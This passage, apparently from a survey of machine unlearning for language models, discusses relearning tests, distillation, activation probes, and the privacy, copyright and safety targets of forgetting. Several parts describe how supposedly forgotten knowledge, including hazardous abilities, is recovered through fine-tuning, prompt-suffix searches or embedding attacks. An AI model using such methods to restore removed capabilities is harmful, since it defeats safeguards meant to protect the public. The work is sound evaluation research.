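The usual indirect evidence comes from relearning. A researcher trains the unlearned model briefly on the forgotten facts, or on related material, and records how quickly the correct answers return. This test assumes that a model relearns faster if its weights still contain part of what it needs.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this assumption with harmless facts, the identifiers of terms in a standard vocabulary of medical signs and symptoms. For some terms, a pretrained model already had latent knowledge, meaning it contained the identifier but did not reliably give it as its most probable answer. Fine-tuning brought accuracy to 100% on these terms and to 60% on the others. The model finished learning the first group by the tenth pass through the data but was still learning the second group up to the twentieth.

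However, 60% is far above zero. Training teaches new facts as well as restoring old ones, so researchers can interpret the speed of recovery only if they know how fast a model that never had the facts would learn them. The table gives invented probabilities for Marlow's street as two models train on the interview.

| Training steps | Unlearned model | Model never trained on the interview |
|---|---|---|
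| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap after ten steps is evidence that the unlearned model still contained some information about the street. If the other model had also reached 0.60 by then, the unlearned model's recovery would not be evidence of this. After 1,000 steps, both models can name the street, so the test can't distinguish them.

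Models with nothing to recover can still score high on relearning tests. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes image classifiers retrained without one class of pictures, which got every picture in that class wrong before relearning. On CIFAR-10, one relearning procedure raised their average accuracy on the missing class to 66%, and another to 12%. On the larger TinyImageNet dataset, both procedures raised it to 85%. If a test used a fixed pass mark, whether these retrained models passed would depend on the relearning procedure and the dataset.

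An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than a retrained one. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned and retrained image generators after 50 steps of relearning. Every unlearned generator recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained generator did on handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The retrained generator was trained without the forgotten digit, so the unlearned ones can't have held less information about it. Unlearning may have damaged them or made them harder to train, which could slow relearning even if the information was still there.

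### Training on some facts to test for others

Deeb and Roger point out that researchers who measure relearning time usually have no reliable baseline. They therefore use facts that cannot be inferred from one another. They split the facts into two sets, T and V, and apply unlearning to both, then retrain the model on T and test it on V. If unlearning removed the information, retraining on T should not improve the model's performance on V; for example, the dates of some events hardly help in guessing the dates of others. But if unlearning only suppressed answers of a certain kind, retraining on T may reverse that suppression for V as well.

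They tested this on Llama 3 with dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. T contained 628 questions in each case and V contained 157. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They then calculated

Recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining on T) / (accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining)

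The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts. With RMU, accuracy on the dates recovered even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

Guessing inflates the recovery rate because it gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%. It would then have recovered about 81% of the original model's margin over guessing.

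A fourth set of facts gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning. Recovery was high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. As a control, they also retrained a model on T that had never learned any of the birth years, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. If the original model scores close to 100%, a recovery rate just under 35% is close to that of a model that never learned the facts. As far as this test can show, the two methods removed nearly all of the information.

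The facts from pretraining had no such control, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without text about the twentieth century. The retrained model might have inferred some dates from related facts that the unlearning didn't target, such as who held office at the time. This seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery across three such different sets of questions, but the test doesn't rule it out.

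Deeb and Roger also built a model in which the information was certainly still present. They fine-tuned only the first half of its layers until the model's accuracy on the birthdays reached 98%, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten but stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T then raised the 35% to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, even when the model fails to state only some people's birthdays. A low recovery rate is weaker evidence of removal. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not restore V. Deeb and Roger do not claim that their test guarantees removal.

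The difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts also appears in later work. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audited unlearned models and found residual knowledge about the famous people in RWKU, but the audits made little difference to the results on TOFU's invented authors. This is a problem for benchmarks like TOFU, because facts added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, although they tried only one data set of this kind.

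### The same outputs from different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that one of them would never have had the unwanted ability. Their original model, with 100 million weights, was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a data-filtered model of the same design was trained only on the English. They then trained the original model to match the data-filtered model's next-token probabilities in both languages, by minimising the KL divergence between them. They did the same with a network that started from random weights. Training one network on another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

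The divergence approached zero for both networks. Judged by its outputs, the original model was no better at Korean than a model never trained on it. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean text for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The original model recovered its Korean ability quickly, while the fresh network and the data-filtered model learned slowly, at about the same pace. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with arithmetic, aiming to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

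A model with two weights illustrates how this can happen. Suppose its output is a × b × x and a is 0. The output is then 0 for every x, so no input can distinguish models with different values of b. Suppose the model is then trained for one step on an example with x = 1 and a target of 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of η. The gradient is −b for the first weight and 0 for the second, so a becomes ηb and the output on that example becomes ηb². With η = 0.005, the output rises to 0.5 if b is 10, but only to 0.00005 if b is 0.1.

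Matching a retrained model's behaviour is therefore a different target from removing information. Lee and colleagues' matched model would pass a comparison of outputs on English and Korean text, but it relearned quickly, which is evidence that its weights still differed from the retrained model's in a way that mattered. The distinction is most important when developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

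The fresh network's slow relearning suggested a remedy that doesn't need a data-filtered model. Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods to the original model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialised network. The new network relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as the data-filtered one. Distillation helped more when the initial unlearning had worked better. In arithmetic, RMU left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that maximises entropy, and distillation helped less after RMU.

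Training a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO, which shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds random noise, and then repairs the damaged model by distillation. More damage slowed relearning but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as the data-filtered model and used 60–80% of the computation. The results were less clear on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model. UNDO lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the cause may be too little distillation, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus. Hazardous biology is also much harder to separate from ordinary biology than Korean is from English.

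### Looking for traces inside the model

Instead of retraining a model, an auditor can examine its activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be membership in the forget set and B the original model's activations. The information that B contains about Y then has two parts:

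I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is the information that the unlearned model's activations no longer contain, and residual knowledge is the information that the original and unlearned models share. Goel and colleagues estimate residual knowledge by training one probe on each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. The table gives their results for Llama on TOFU, with forget quality for comparison.

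| Algorithm | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 |

By this measure, every algorithm left traces that retraining would not have. The exact figures call for some caution because the two kinds of knowledge should add up to the information in the original model. That information is the same in every row, but the totals are 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The method gives a lower bound on residual knowledge, so it may miss more in some rows than in others.

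A further limitation is that the probes detect only membership in the forget set. A model's activations might show that a question concerns a forgotten author even if the model has lost all information about her books. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future audits look for specific sensitive attributes.

Facts can also remain in a model when probes find few traces of them. RMU had the lowest residual knowledge in all three models that Goel and colleagues tested, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts after RMU, including the birthdays that the other two methods they tested had largely removed. This is probably because RMU changes the activations that the probes examine but leaves much of the stored information in the weights. The audit still has some value as a warning, because residual knowledge correlated with the success of two known attacks (coefficients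 between 0.45 and 0.71), more strongly than a membership inference score did.

It is also unclear whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which activations represent something only in relation to a task. The activations must carry the relevant information and play a causal role in how the model performs the task. A successful probe is evidence only that the activations carry the information.

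These results would be easier to interpret if researchers knew where a model stores each fact. Attribution methods estimate which weights are responsible for an answer, but testing an unlearning method against those estimates measures only whether the two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this circularity in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, the only weights that training on text about that group could change. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set.

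Boglioni and colleagues measure an unlearning method's precision as the probability that a random weight assigned to the forget set shows stronger signs of being changed by the method than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. SimNPO was the best existing method at suppressing email addresses in the smaller model, but its precision was only 0.515. A simple gradient method scored 0.915 when they confined its changes to the weights assigned to the forget set, though this restriction makes a high score almost inevitable.

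Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on other invented people and checked whether any forgotten details resurfaced. The confined method leaked the fewest email addresses, which supports the idea that changing the right weights makes removal more durable. But SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, so such precision may not always be necessary. They also concede that ordinary models may not store memorised details in a small set of weights. If so, no method could match the confined one on those models, because there would be no such set to find.

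### Does a model know what it can state only after training?

Models can fail to state facts they contain even when nobody has tried to make them forget. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model "perfectly knows" an answer by an internal measure but is very unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. They found that the leading models had stored nearly all the facts in their test, and that letting a model think before answering recovered a substantial share of those it had failed to retrieve. Since thinking doesn't change the weights, the model must have already contained the information or inferred it from other information it contained.

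It is harder to say whether a model knows a fact that returns only after further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting, or adjusting the activations as the model runs, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By this criterion, Lee and colleagues' matched model lacks Korean unless a prompt or an adjustment can restore it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) uses a more permissive definition, which counts a capability as already present in a pretrained model if fine-tuning can bring it out with far less data than pretraining used. By that definition, the matched model probably still has Korean, though the definition doesn't specify how much less data is enough.

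Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the idea of a model having a capability has received little scrutiny, although regulators and researchers increasingly test for capabilities. The way we talk about people doesn't settle what the idea means either. A woman who spoke Korean as a child may be unable to hold a conversation today but need only a month of practice to do so, while a beginner would need years. The matched model is in the same position, so the claim that it "knows" Korean could mean either that it can use the language now or that it could relearn it quickly.

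A tester also has to decide how much training to allow before the test starts teaching the facts anew. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much generalisable information a model absorbs from its training examples:

EDL = sum over the training examples of (loss on the example before the model trains on it − final model's average loss on new examples)

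For example, suppose two models guess at random on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question. The first already contains the right rule and needs one example to select it. Its loss then drops to zero, so its EDL is 2 bits. The second has to learn the rule, and its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to zero over 100 examples, so its EDL is about 100 bits. Both models start and finish with the same accuracy, but the second has absorbed about 50 times as much information from its training.

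This reasoning supports Deeb and Roger's use of independent facts. Random birthdays are like random labels to a model that has never learned them, and Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL for random labels is zero. Further training on T shouldn't teach such a model anything about V, so in principle a tester can train for as long as necessary. The model may improve somewhat early on by learning the answer format, but Deeb and Roger allow for this by giving the original model the same multiple-choice training.

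Skills are harder to test. Deeb and Roger note that programming is hard to divide into independent parts, and practice with some Korean sentences likewise helps a model with others. Any amount of training on such a skill might teach it as well as revive it, so the tester needs a model that never had the skill for comparison. A fixed limit in bits would not remove that need, because EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. The same model could fall below the limit with one learning rate and above it with another.

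## Do the reasons for forgetting settle what the target should be?

A fact that stays in a model's weights but never reaches a user may be harmless for one purpose and unacceptable for another. A songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop reciting her lyrics may not care what its weights contain, while someone whose medical records a company used without permission may object to any trace of those records. A natural proposal is to decide what counts as success based on why something must be forgotten.

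Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, examine the reasons for forgetting in copyright, privacy and safety. They argue that researchers must judge a method against the rules of a particular area, and they doubt that unlearning will deliver full legal compliance in any of the three.

### What removal and suppression can reach

Cooper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of target. Observed information is anything in the training data, such as a sentence that gives Susan's telephone number. Latent information is what a model can derive from patterns it has learned, even though it is not in the data. If one document says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts are more complex combinations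 of observed and latent information, such as Spiderman, justice or mathematical reasoning. Cooper and colleagues concede that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

A developer can delete only observed information from the training data. The data contains no record of Carlos's visit to Philadelphia, so the developer can't delete that fact directly, although deleting either document would probably prevent the inference. Developers can try to suppress all three kinds of target, either by changing the model or by adding a filter to the system around it, but they can't guarantee that the unwanted content will never appear. These limits lead to five mismatches between the goals of unlearning and its methods. The examples in the table are adapted from the paper.

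| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Suppression does not replace removal | A law requires a company to delete a training record, and the company only adds a filter |
| Removal does not guarantee suppression | A model retrained without a telephone number still generates it |
| A model is not the same as its outputs | A user supplies someone's age and address, and the model infers their health from what it learned about similar people |
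| Outputs are not the same as their uses | A harmless detail about a chemical reaction completes someone's recipe for a poison |
| Unlearning has unintended effects | Removing some facts changes the model's answers about unrelated ones |

The second mismatch is the most serious problem for the proposal, because the most definite target doesn't fully satisfy a common reason for forgetting. People who ask a company to delete their telephone number usually want nobody to get it from the model. Retraining makes the model less likely to reveal the number, but a model that has learned the format of telephone numbers could still produce the right one by chance. If it has the area code and generates the other seven digits at random, the chance is one in ten million per attempt, which few people would worry about. The risk is much higher for a famous cartoon character, whose appearance a model can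 learn from many other sources.

### Copyright: similar outputs without the original

US copyright protects original expression, such as a particular image or paragraph, but not the ideas or facts in it. This rules out some targets, because a model that can no longer name Harry Potter's friends has forgotten more than copyright requires. Jha and colleagues' CleanSlate benchmark accounts for this limit by testing whether a model can still state facts about the works it has stopped reciting.

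It is harder to say which outputs a model must stop producing. Courts ask whether a copy is substantially similar to the original in its expression, and Cooper and colleagues point out that no formula can settle this. The usual tests are subjective, and copying a colour scheme may be a problem for one work but not for another. Even a perfect measure of similarity would not be enough, because fair use permits some close copies, depending on their purpose and effect on the market for the original. The same picture of Spiderman might be lawful in a parody but not on a lunchbox, and a forget loss includes no information about what a user will do with the picture.

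Retraining without the protected works doesn't solve the problem either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still generates pictures that a court might find substantially similar to the character, because the data include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. A developer who trained on Disney's images and then perfectly unlearned them could get the same outputs. To remove the photographs too, the developer would have to decide whether people in character costumes count as images of Mickey Mouse, and might also have to remove other cartoon mice.

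A company accused of copying a picture might also try to use retraining as evidence. Independent creation is a defence under US law, so the company could retrain its model without the picture and show that the new model still produces a close match. Cooper and colleagues reject this argument because the data may contain other copies of the picture or works based on it, and because chance affects every training run. Suppose 30% of models trained with the picture produce a close match, compared with 10% of models trained without it. A company that retrained once would have a 10% chance of getting a model that seemed to clear it, even though training on the picture had tripled the rate of close matches.

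Suppression fits the usual complaint better, since the complaint is about infringing output. A filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the whole system has to keep information that the model was supposed to lose. A rights holder who cares only about outputs has no reason to object. Cooper and colleagues set aside whether the weights themselves count as an unlawful copy, although they note that US courts had so far rejected claims that models are derivative works (new works based on an earlier one). Whether a model that can recite a song contains a copy of it is a separate question, and the answer may differ between countries. Where the answer is yes, a filter leaves the copy in place, and the rights holder may have grounds to demand removal. The purpose of copyright therefore suggests targeting expression rather than facts, but it doesn't settle how similar an output must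 be to infringe or, in some places, whether to choose removal or suppression.

### Three ways of not knowing

People who ask for privacy want different things from a model. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of forgetting. In the strongest, the model never learned the information, or has forgotten it exactly, as if it had never learned it. Developers achieve this by keeping the material out of training or by retraining without it. In a weaker kind, the model learned the information but forgot it imperfectly, so it could resurface. Approximate methods offer only this kind. In the weakest, the model retains the information but does not act on it. GitHub took this approach when users found that its coding assistant, Copilot, could reproduce public code almost exactly. It added a filter for exact matches instead of retraining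 the model.

Aslam and colleagues argue for forgetting on ethical as well as legal grounds. They draw on the philosopher Rima Basu, who argues that people can have a duty to forget when remembering would unjustly limit someone's identity or social status. Expunging a juvenile arrest record is an example.

In their hypothetical case, someone posts false allegations of fraud about a man named Dorian on anonymous forums. The posts later disappear from the web and the story never spreads, but a language model has already trained on them. Because Dorian's name is unique, the model links it firmly to the allegations and repeats them even when users ask about something else. Dorian asks the developer to remove the association. The developer uses an approximate method and tries to preserve the model's information about his work as an entrepreneur and his skill as a gardener.

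This request is unusually close to having a single right answer. The posts were the only source, so the forget set can be complete, and a retrained model would have almost no reason to connect Dorian with fraud. The unlearned model should therefore give the allegation a very low probability, whether the aim is to match retraining or to prevent disclosure. Those aims conflicted for Edda Marlow's birthplace, because a retrained model would often name it. The remaining uncertainty is whether the method worked. Aslam and colleagues think Dorian would expect complete removal, and they doubt that current approximate methods can provide it.

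The target would be less clear if a newspaper had reported the allegations and explained why they were false. Deleting only the forum posts would leave the model able to discuss the allegations, while deleting the newspaper article too would remove the correction. A model that can refute the allegations might protect Dorian's reputation better. If a user pasted an old copy of a post into a prompt, a model trained without the story would have little basis for disputing it. Cooper and colleagues mention that Virginia's privacy law provides for correcting data as well as deleting them. The aim of protecting Dorian's reputation can therefore support either removing all information about the allegations or keeping enough to refute them.

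### Can someone object to information that nobody sees?

Aslam and colleagues argue that a person may object to a system holding information about them even if it never discloses it. They compare this with a state that collects detailed records of its citizens' whereabouts and promises never to use or share them. Even if the promise is convincing, citizens can reasonably object that the state shouldn't have the records at all. If the same applies to language models, even a perfect filter would not satisfy someone whose data a developer had used without consent.

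The comparison is convincing when someone could still get at the information, since a state can open its files and a developer can switch off a filter. It is less convincing for traces in the weights that nobody could recover. Aslam and colleagues' own definition supports this limit, because they say a system knows something only if it can retrieve, reproduce or act on it under appropriate conditions. Their objection therefore requires more than suppression, but perhaps less than Deeb and Roger's standard, under which the weights contain no information about the answer.

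Lack of consent and fear of exposure also lead to different targets. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if someone objects that they did not consent, removing their data may be enough. The model might still infer their health from data about other people who did consent, but that would not necessarily be a further wrong. Removing the data would not be enough for someone who fears exposure, because a correct inference is as harmful to them as a leaked record.

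The remedies for the two complaints can conflict. To stop a system from repeating the allegations against Dorian, a filter may have to store his name and a description of what it must block. Facebook once had a similar problem with intimate images shared without consent. It asked the people affected to upload the pictures to another tool so that it could recognise and remove them from its platform. Someone who objects mainly to a company holding the material might reasonably refuse.

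### "Ought implies can" and the cost of retraining

Aslam and colleagues decide which demands are fair using the principle that ought implies can, meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. We can't demand that a friend forget exactly how we embarrassed ourselves, because human memory doesn't allow it. But developers can in principle retrain a model. Aslam and colleagues conclude that, since stronger forms of forgetting are possible for machines, they may also be obligatory.

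The principle says that if someone ought to do something, they can do it, but the reverse does not follow. Being able to do something removes the excuse that it is impossible, but does not create a duty to do it. A company can give away all its profits, but this alone doesn't mean that it must. Aslam and colleagues seem to accept that cost matters, because they ask developers who choose a weaker kind of forgetting to explain why the urgency of the request does not justify the cost of a stronger one. If cost matters, the reason for the request is only one consideration.

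Suppose retraining costs $50 million and takes three months. Few people would think Dorian alone could demand it. If the developer retrained once a year and 10,000 people had asked for removal, the cost would be $5,000 per person. But someone whose request just missed the start of a run would wait 15 months for the new model. A fair response might be to filter the allegations immediately and leave the posts out of the next training run, which combines suppression now with removal later.

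Aslam and colleagues' main evidence that retraining is feasible comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 but kept the works of artists who had objected to the model's use of their styles. Aslam and colleagues infer that the company could have left out the artists' works too and chose not to. This is good evidence that a developer can exclude material from a new version, but weaker evidence that retraining on request is feasible, because the company was training a new version anyway.

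Retraining also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion that can imitate the artists' styles are still available online. If the developer can no longer remove those copies, "ought implies can" limits what the artists can now demand of it. The duty would have to apply earlier, to the decisions to train on the works and release the model. Aslam and colleagues question whether the developer should have made those decisions.

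### What European law requires of a model

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a broad right to have organisations delete their personal data, with exceptions such as when keeping the data serves the public interest or certain kinds of research. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the right covers trained models as well as training records, but Cooper and colleagues stress that this is still under debate. They consider it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model will also have learned from thousands of other people's data. It is therefore still unclear whether the right to erasure requires a developer to retrain the model, alter its weights or block some of its answers.

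Europe's top court developed the right to be forgotten in cases about search engines, where the remedy was a form of suppression. In 2014, Mario Costeja González won a case that required Google to remove outdated information about his financial difficulties from its search results. In 2019, the court ruled that Google must hide such results on its European versions. Cooper and colleagues read the ruling as not necessarily requiring Google to delete the underlying data. Google only had to prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", people in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the person's name. These cases are an uncertain guide to language models, because a model can output the information itself rather than direct users to pages that other people have published.

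Regulators have addressed more directly whether a model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the work of national data protection authorities, rejects the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. National authorities decide case by case and must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, a 2025 presentation by Jambert and De Cicco of the board's secretariat, includes among the relevant evidence a model's resistance to membership inference, reconstruction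 of training data and word-for-word repetition.

This test requires more than suppression because it covers extraction from the model as well as answers to queries. It also differs from the retraining standard. A model retrained without the interview with Edda Marlow would meet that standard perfectly, but it could hardly count as anonymous if it still named her birthplace from other documents in its training data. The test applies to everyone in the training data. Removing every trace of Dorian would not make a model anonymous if it could still reveal another person's address, so the test doesn't determine what a developer owes one person who asks for erasure.

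If a company trained a model unlawfully and personal data remain in it, the original violation may also make later use of the model unlawful. If the company can show that the model is now anonymous, so that running it no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to that use. Jambert and De Cicco describe this as a high standard to meet, and add that authorities can still act against the original training. *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights group EDRi, warns that ambiguities in the EDPB's opinion may let companies evade the rules.

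The board returned to the subject in July 2026 with new guidelines on anonymisation. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) explains that data may still count as personal if someone can pick out one person's record, connect it with other data or draw inferences about that person. If authorities apply the inference criterion to language models, a fact that the model infers could matter even if it appears in no training record. The board also adopted draft guidelines on web scraping, the automated collection of online text and images. The draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), notes that people often don't know that someone is collecting their data. A right that depends on individual requests is of limited use to them.

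A specific privacy complaint narrows the target considerably. Lack of consent is a reason to remove the person's data, and fear of exposure is a reason to prevent both leaks and inferences. But one person may have both complaints, and even the EDPB's demanding test leaves each authority to judge how small a risk must be.

### Safety: the same answer for different users

Unlearning for safety is meant to prevent harm, which depends on what people do with a model's outputs. In a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, the US government expressed concern about models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons. Whether a model does this depends partly on what its users already know, so nobody can tell from the weights alone.

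Some targets are still fairly clear. Cooper and colleagues mention the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, which a developer could try to leave out of the training data. Most dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate. The formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from a high-school chemistry course, and removing everything in the course would be excessive. A model that keeps the chemistry and reasons well may still be able to work out the formulas after documents about poisons are deleted.

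Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. Suppose a student and a would-be poisoner ask the same question about a chemical reaction, and the poisoner already has the rest of a recipe and needs only this detail. The answer is dangerous to give to the poisoner but not to the student. If the system can't tell them apart, the developer must choose between helping both and refusing both. The aim of preventing harm does not determine how many students' questions the system should refuse in order to stop one poisoner. Cooper and colleagues note that the multiple-choice questions in WMDP do not test this kind of open-ended help.

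The right target also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that hosts the model can filter questions and answers, but it can't make other people use those filters once it publishes the weights. Researchers have restored hazardous abilities after unlearning by training a model on unrelated, harmless text. The same safety purpose may therefore allow suppression for a hosted model but require more durable removal for a downloadable one.

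Cooper and colleagues recommend that judges and policymakers ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than expect perfect results. For example, a regulator might decide against a large fine if a company had removed the specified training data and suppressed related outputs, even if the model occasionally produced something similar. This makes the developer's conduct part of the standard, but someone must still decide what effort is reasonable. A failure rate of one in a thousand might be acceptable for a filter that stops a chatbot from reciting a song but far too high for one that stops it from explaining how to make a pathogen.

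## Which methods can fairly be called unlearning?

A regulator who asks for reasonable efforts needs to know what a company did, but can't tell from the word "unlearning". One company might retrain its model without a song, another might train the model to refuse requests for the lyrics, and a third might put a filter in front of an unchanged model. All three could report that they had unlearned the song, and researchers disagree about which would be right.

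### Four uses of one word

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues argued for the narrowest use of "machine unlearning". They would reserve the term for making a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Their main argument is that readers who take "unlearning" to mean deletion will believe a method did more than the evidence supports. Some papers introduce their goal as deleting data, then report success because the model fails a set of questions.

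Yoon and colleagues sort the remaining methods by their primary aim. Suppression lowers the probability of chosen outputs, as gradient ascent and NPO do. Obfuscation makes the model unreliable on a subject, for instance by scrambling its activations with RMU. Editing replaces one answer with another, refusal trains the model to decline, and inference-time interventions control prompts or outputs without changing the weights. A single system can combine several of these. Yoon and colleagues consider all of them useful and object only to the shared name "unlearning".

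Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the term "unlearning" for removing a concept, which extends beyond the listed examples, just as learning does. They call Yoon and colleagues' goal "untraining".

The two proposals use "unlearning" for opposite goals. Suppose the developer with 500 toxic comments changes the model so that it is exactly like one retrained without them, but it still writes toxic comments. Yoon and colleagues would say that the developer has unlearned the comments, while Triantafillou and colleagues would say that the developer has untrained them but failed to unlearn toxicity.

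Liu and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, use "unlearning" much more broadly, to mean eliminating the influence of chosen targets, and the abilities associated with them, while preserving performance on everything else. The target can be a set of documents or a general concept, and the forget set need not come from the training data. They connect removing data with intellectual property and removing abilities with safety.

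Liu and colleagues doubt that methods which change only the prompt produce "genuinely unlearned models". They also distinguish unlearning from model editing, because editing creates new answers. That distinction is hard to maintain, since they count Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment as unlearning even though it trained the model on substitutes such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch".

Ren and colleagues call all of these methods unlearning but divide them by intention. Their removal-intended group contains gradient ascent, NPO and task arithmetic, which subtracts a learned change from the weights. Their suppression-intended group contains refusal training, wrong answers, RMU and filters. This division is useful for showing what a method's designers were trying to do, but the method may not achieve it.

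Researchers have not settled on a single use of the term "unlearning." *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still defines it by closeness to the distribution of retrained models. Adopting Triantafillou and colleagues' terms would mean renaming this whole line of work, going back to the early papers on privacy.

### Good intentions and actual removal

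Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent, the standard method intended to remove knowledge, mostly behaves like suppression. They cite experiments in which a model that fails a full question from the TOFU benchmark answers correctly when given only part of it. In another study, an automated search for text to append to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without access to the weights.

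One proposed explanation is that the loss penalises correct answers whenever a forget-set prompt appears, so the model may learn to treat such a prompt as a signal to answer badly. Two findings support this. After unlearning, the activations for forget-set questions formed a cluster far from the others, while those for questions about retained authors and authors the model had never seen stayed close together. When testers put a forget-set question next to an ordinary one, the model often failed the ordinary one too.

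The separate cluster shows that the model recognises the forbidden questions, which a retrained model should not do, but it doesn't show that the model still has the answers. The attacks test that more directly, but they need controls. Ren and colleagues report that a powerful attack that adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt instead of its words can make a model produce text it never trained on, so the attack itself can supply the information it seems to recover.

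Which weights a method changes can also matter more than its loss. If developers run gradient ascent through LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and only a small set of added weights changes. Ren and colleagues point out that this can't erase what the base model learned, whatever the loss. As long as the added weights remain separate, anyone with the files can leave them out and recover the original model.

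### Objections to the strict definition

Many people who ask a model to forget something have a policy in mind, such as no instructions for making bombs or no facts about a certain person. They may count any method that delivers the policy as unlearning. Yoon and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what such a policy covers. Even when a method uses a map of related facts, someone must choose how far along the map the forgetting should extend, and the training data don't determine that choice.

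A retraining target describes what the model would have been like without certain data, whereas a policy limits what the model may output, regardless of where it learned the content. This difference, rather than precision, separates the two goals. Jha and colleagues' rule for songs, a probability below 0.001 for the next 100 characters, is at least as exact as many retraining targets, which don't specify the measure of distance or the training procedure. Yoon and colleagues accept that vagueness is not the core issue.

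Despite this distinction, Yoon and colleagues accept that not answering is enough when the only risk is exposure to users. They say it is not enough when other people may train or compress the model later, or when the unwanted data gave the model a general ability that no list of forbidden questions would reveal.

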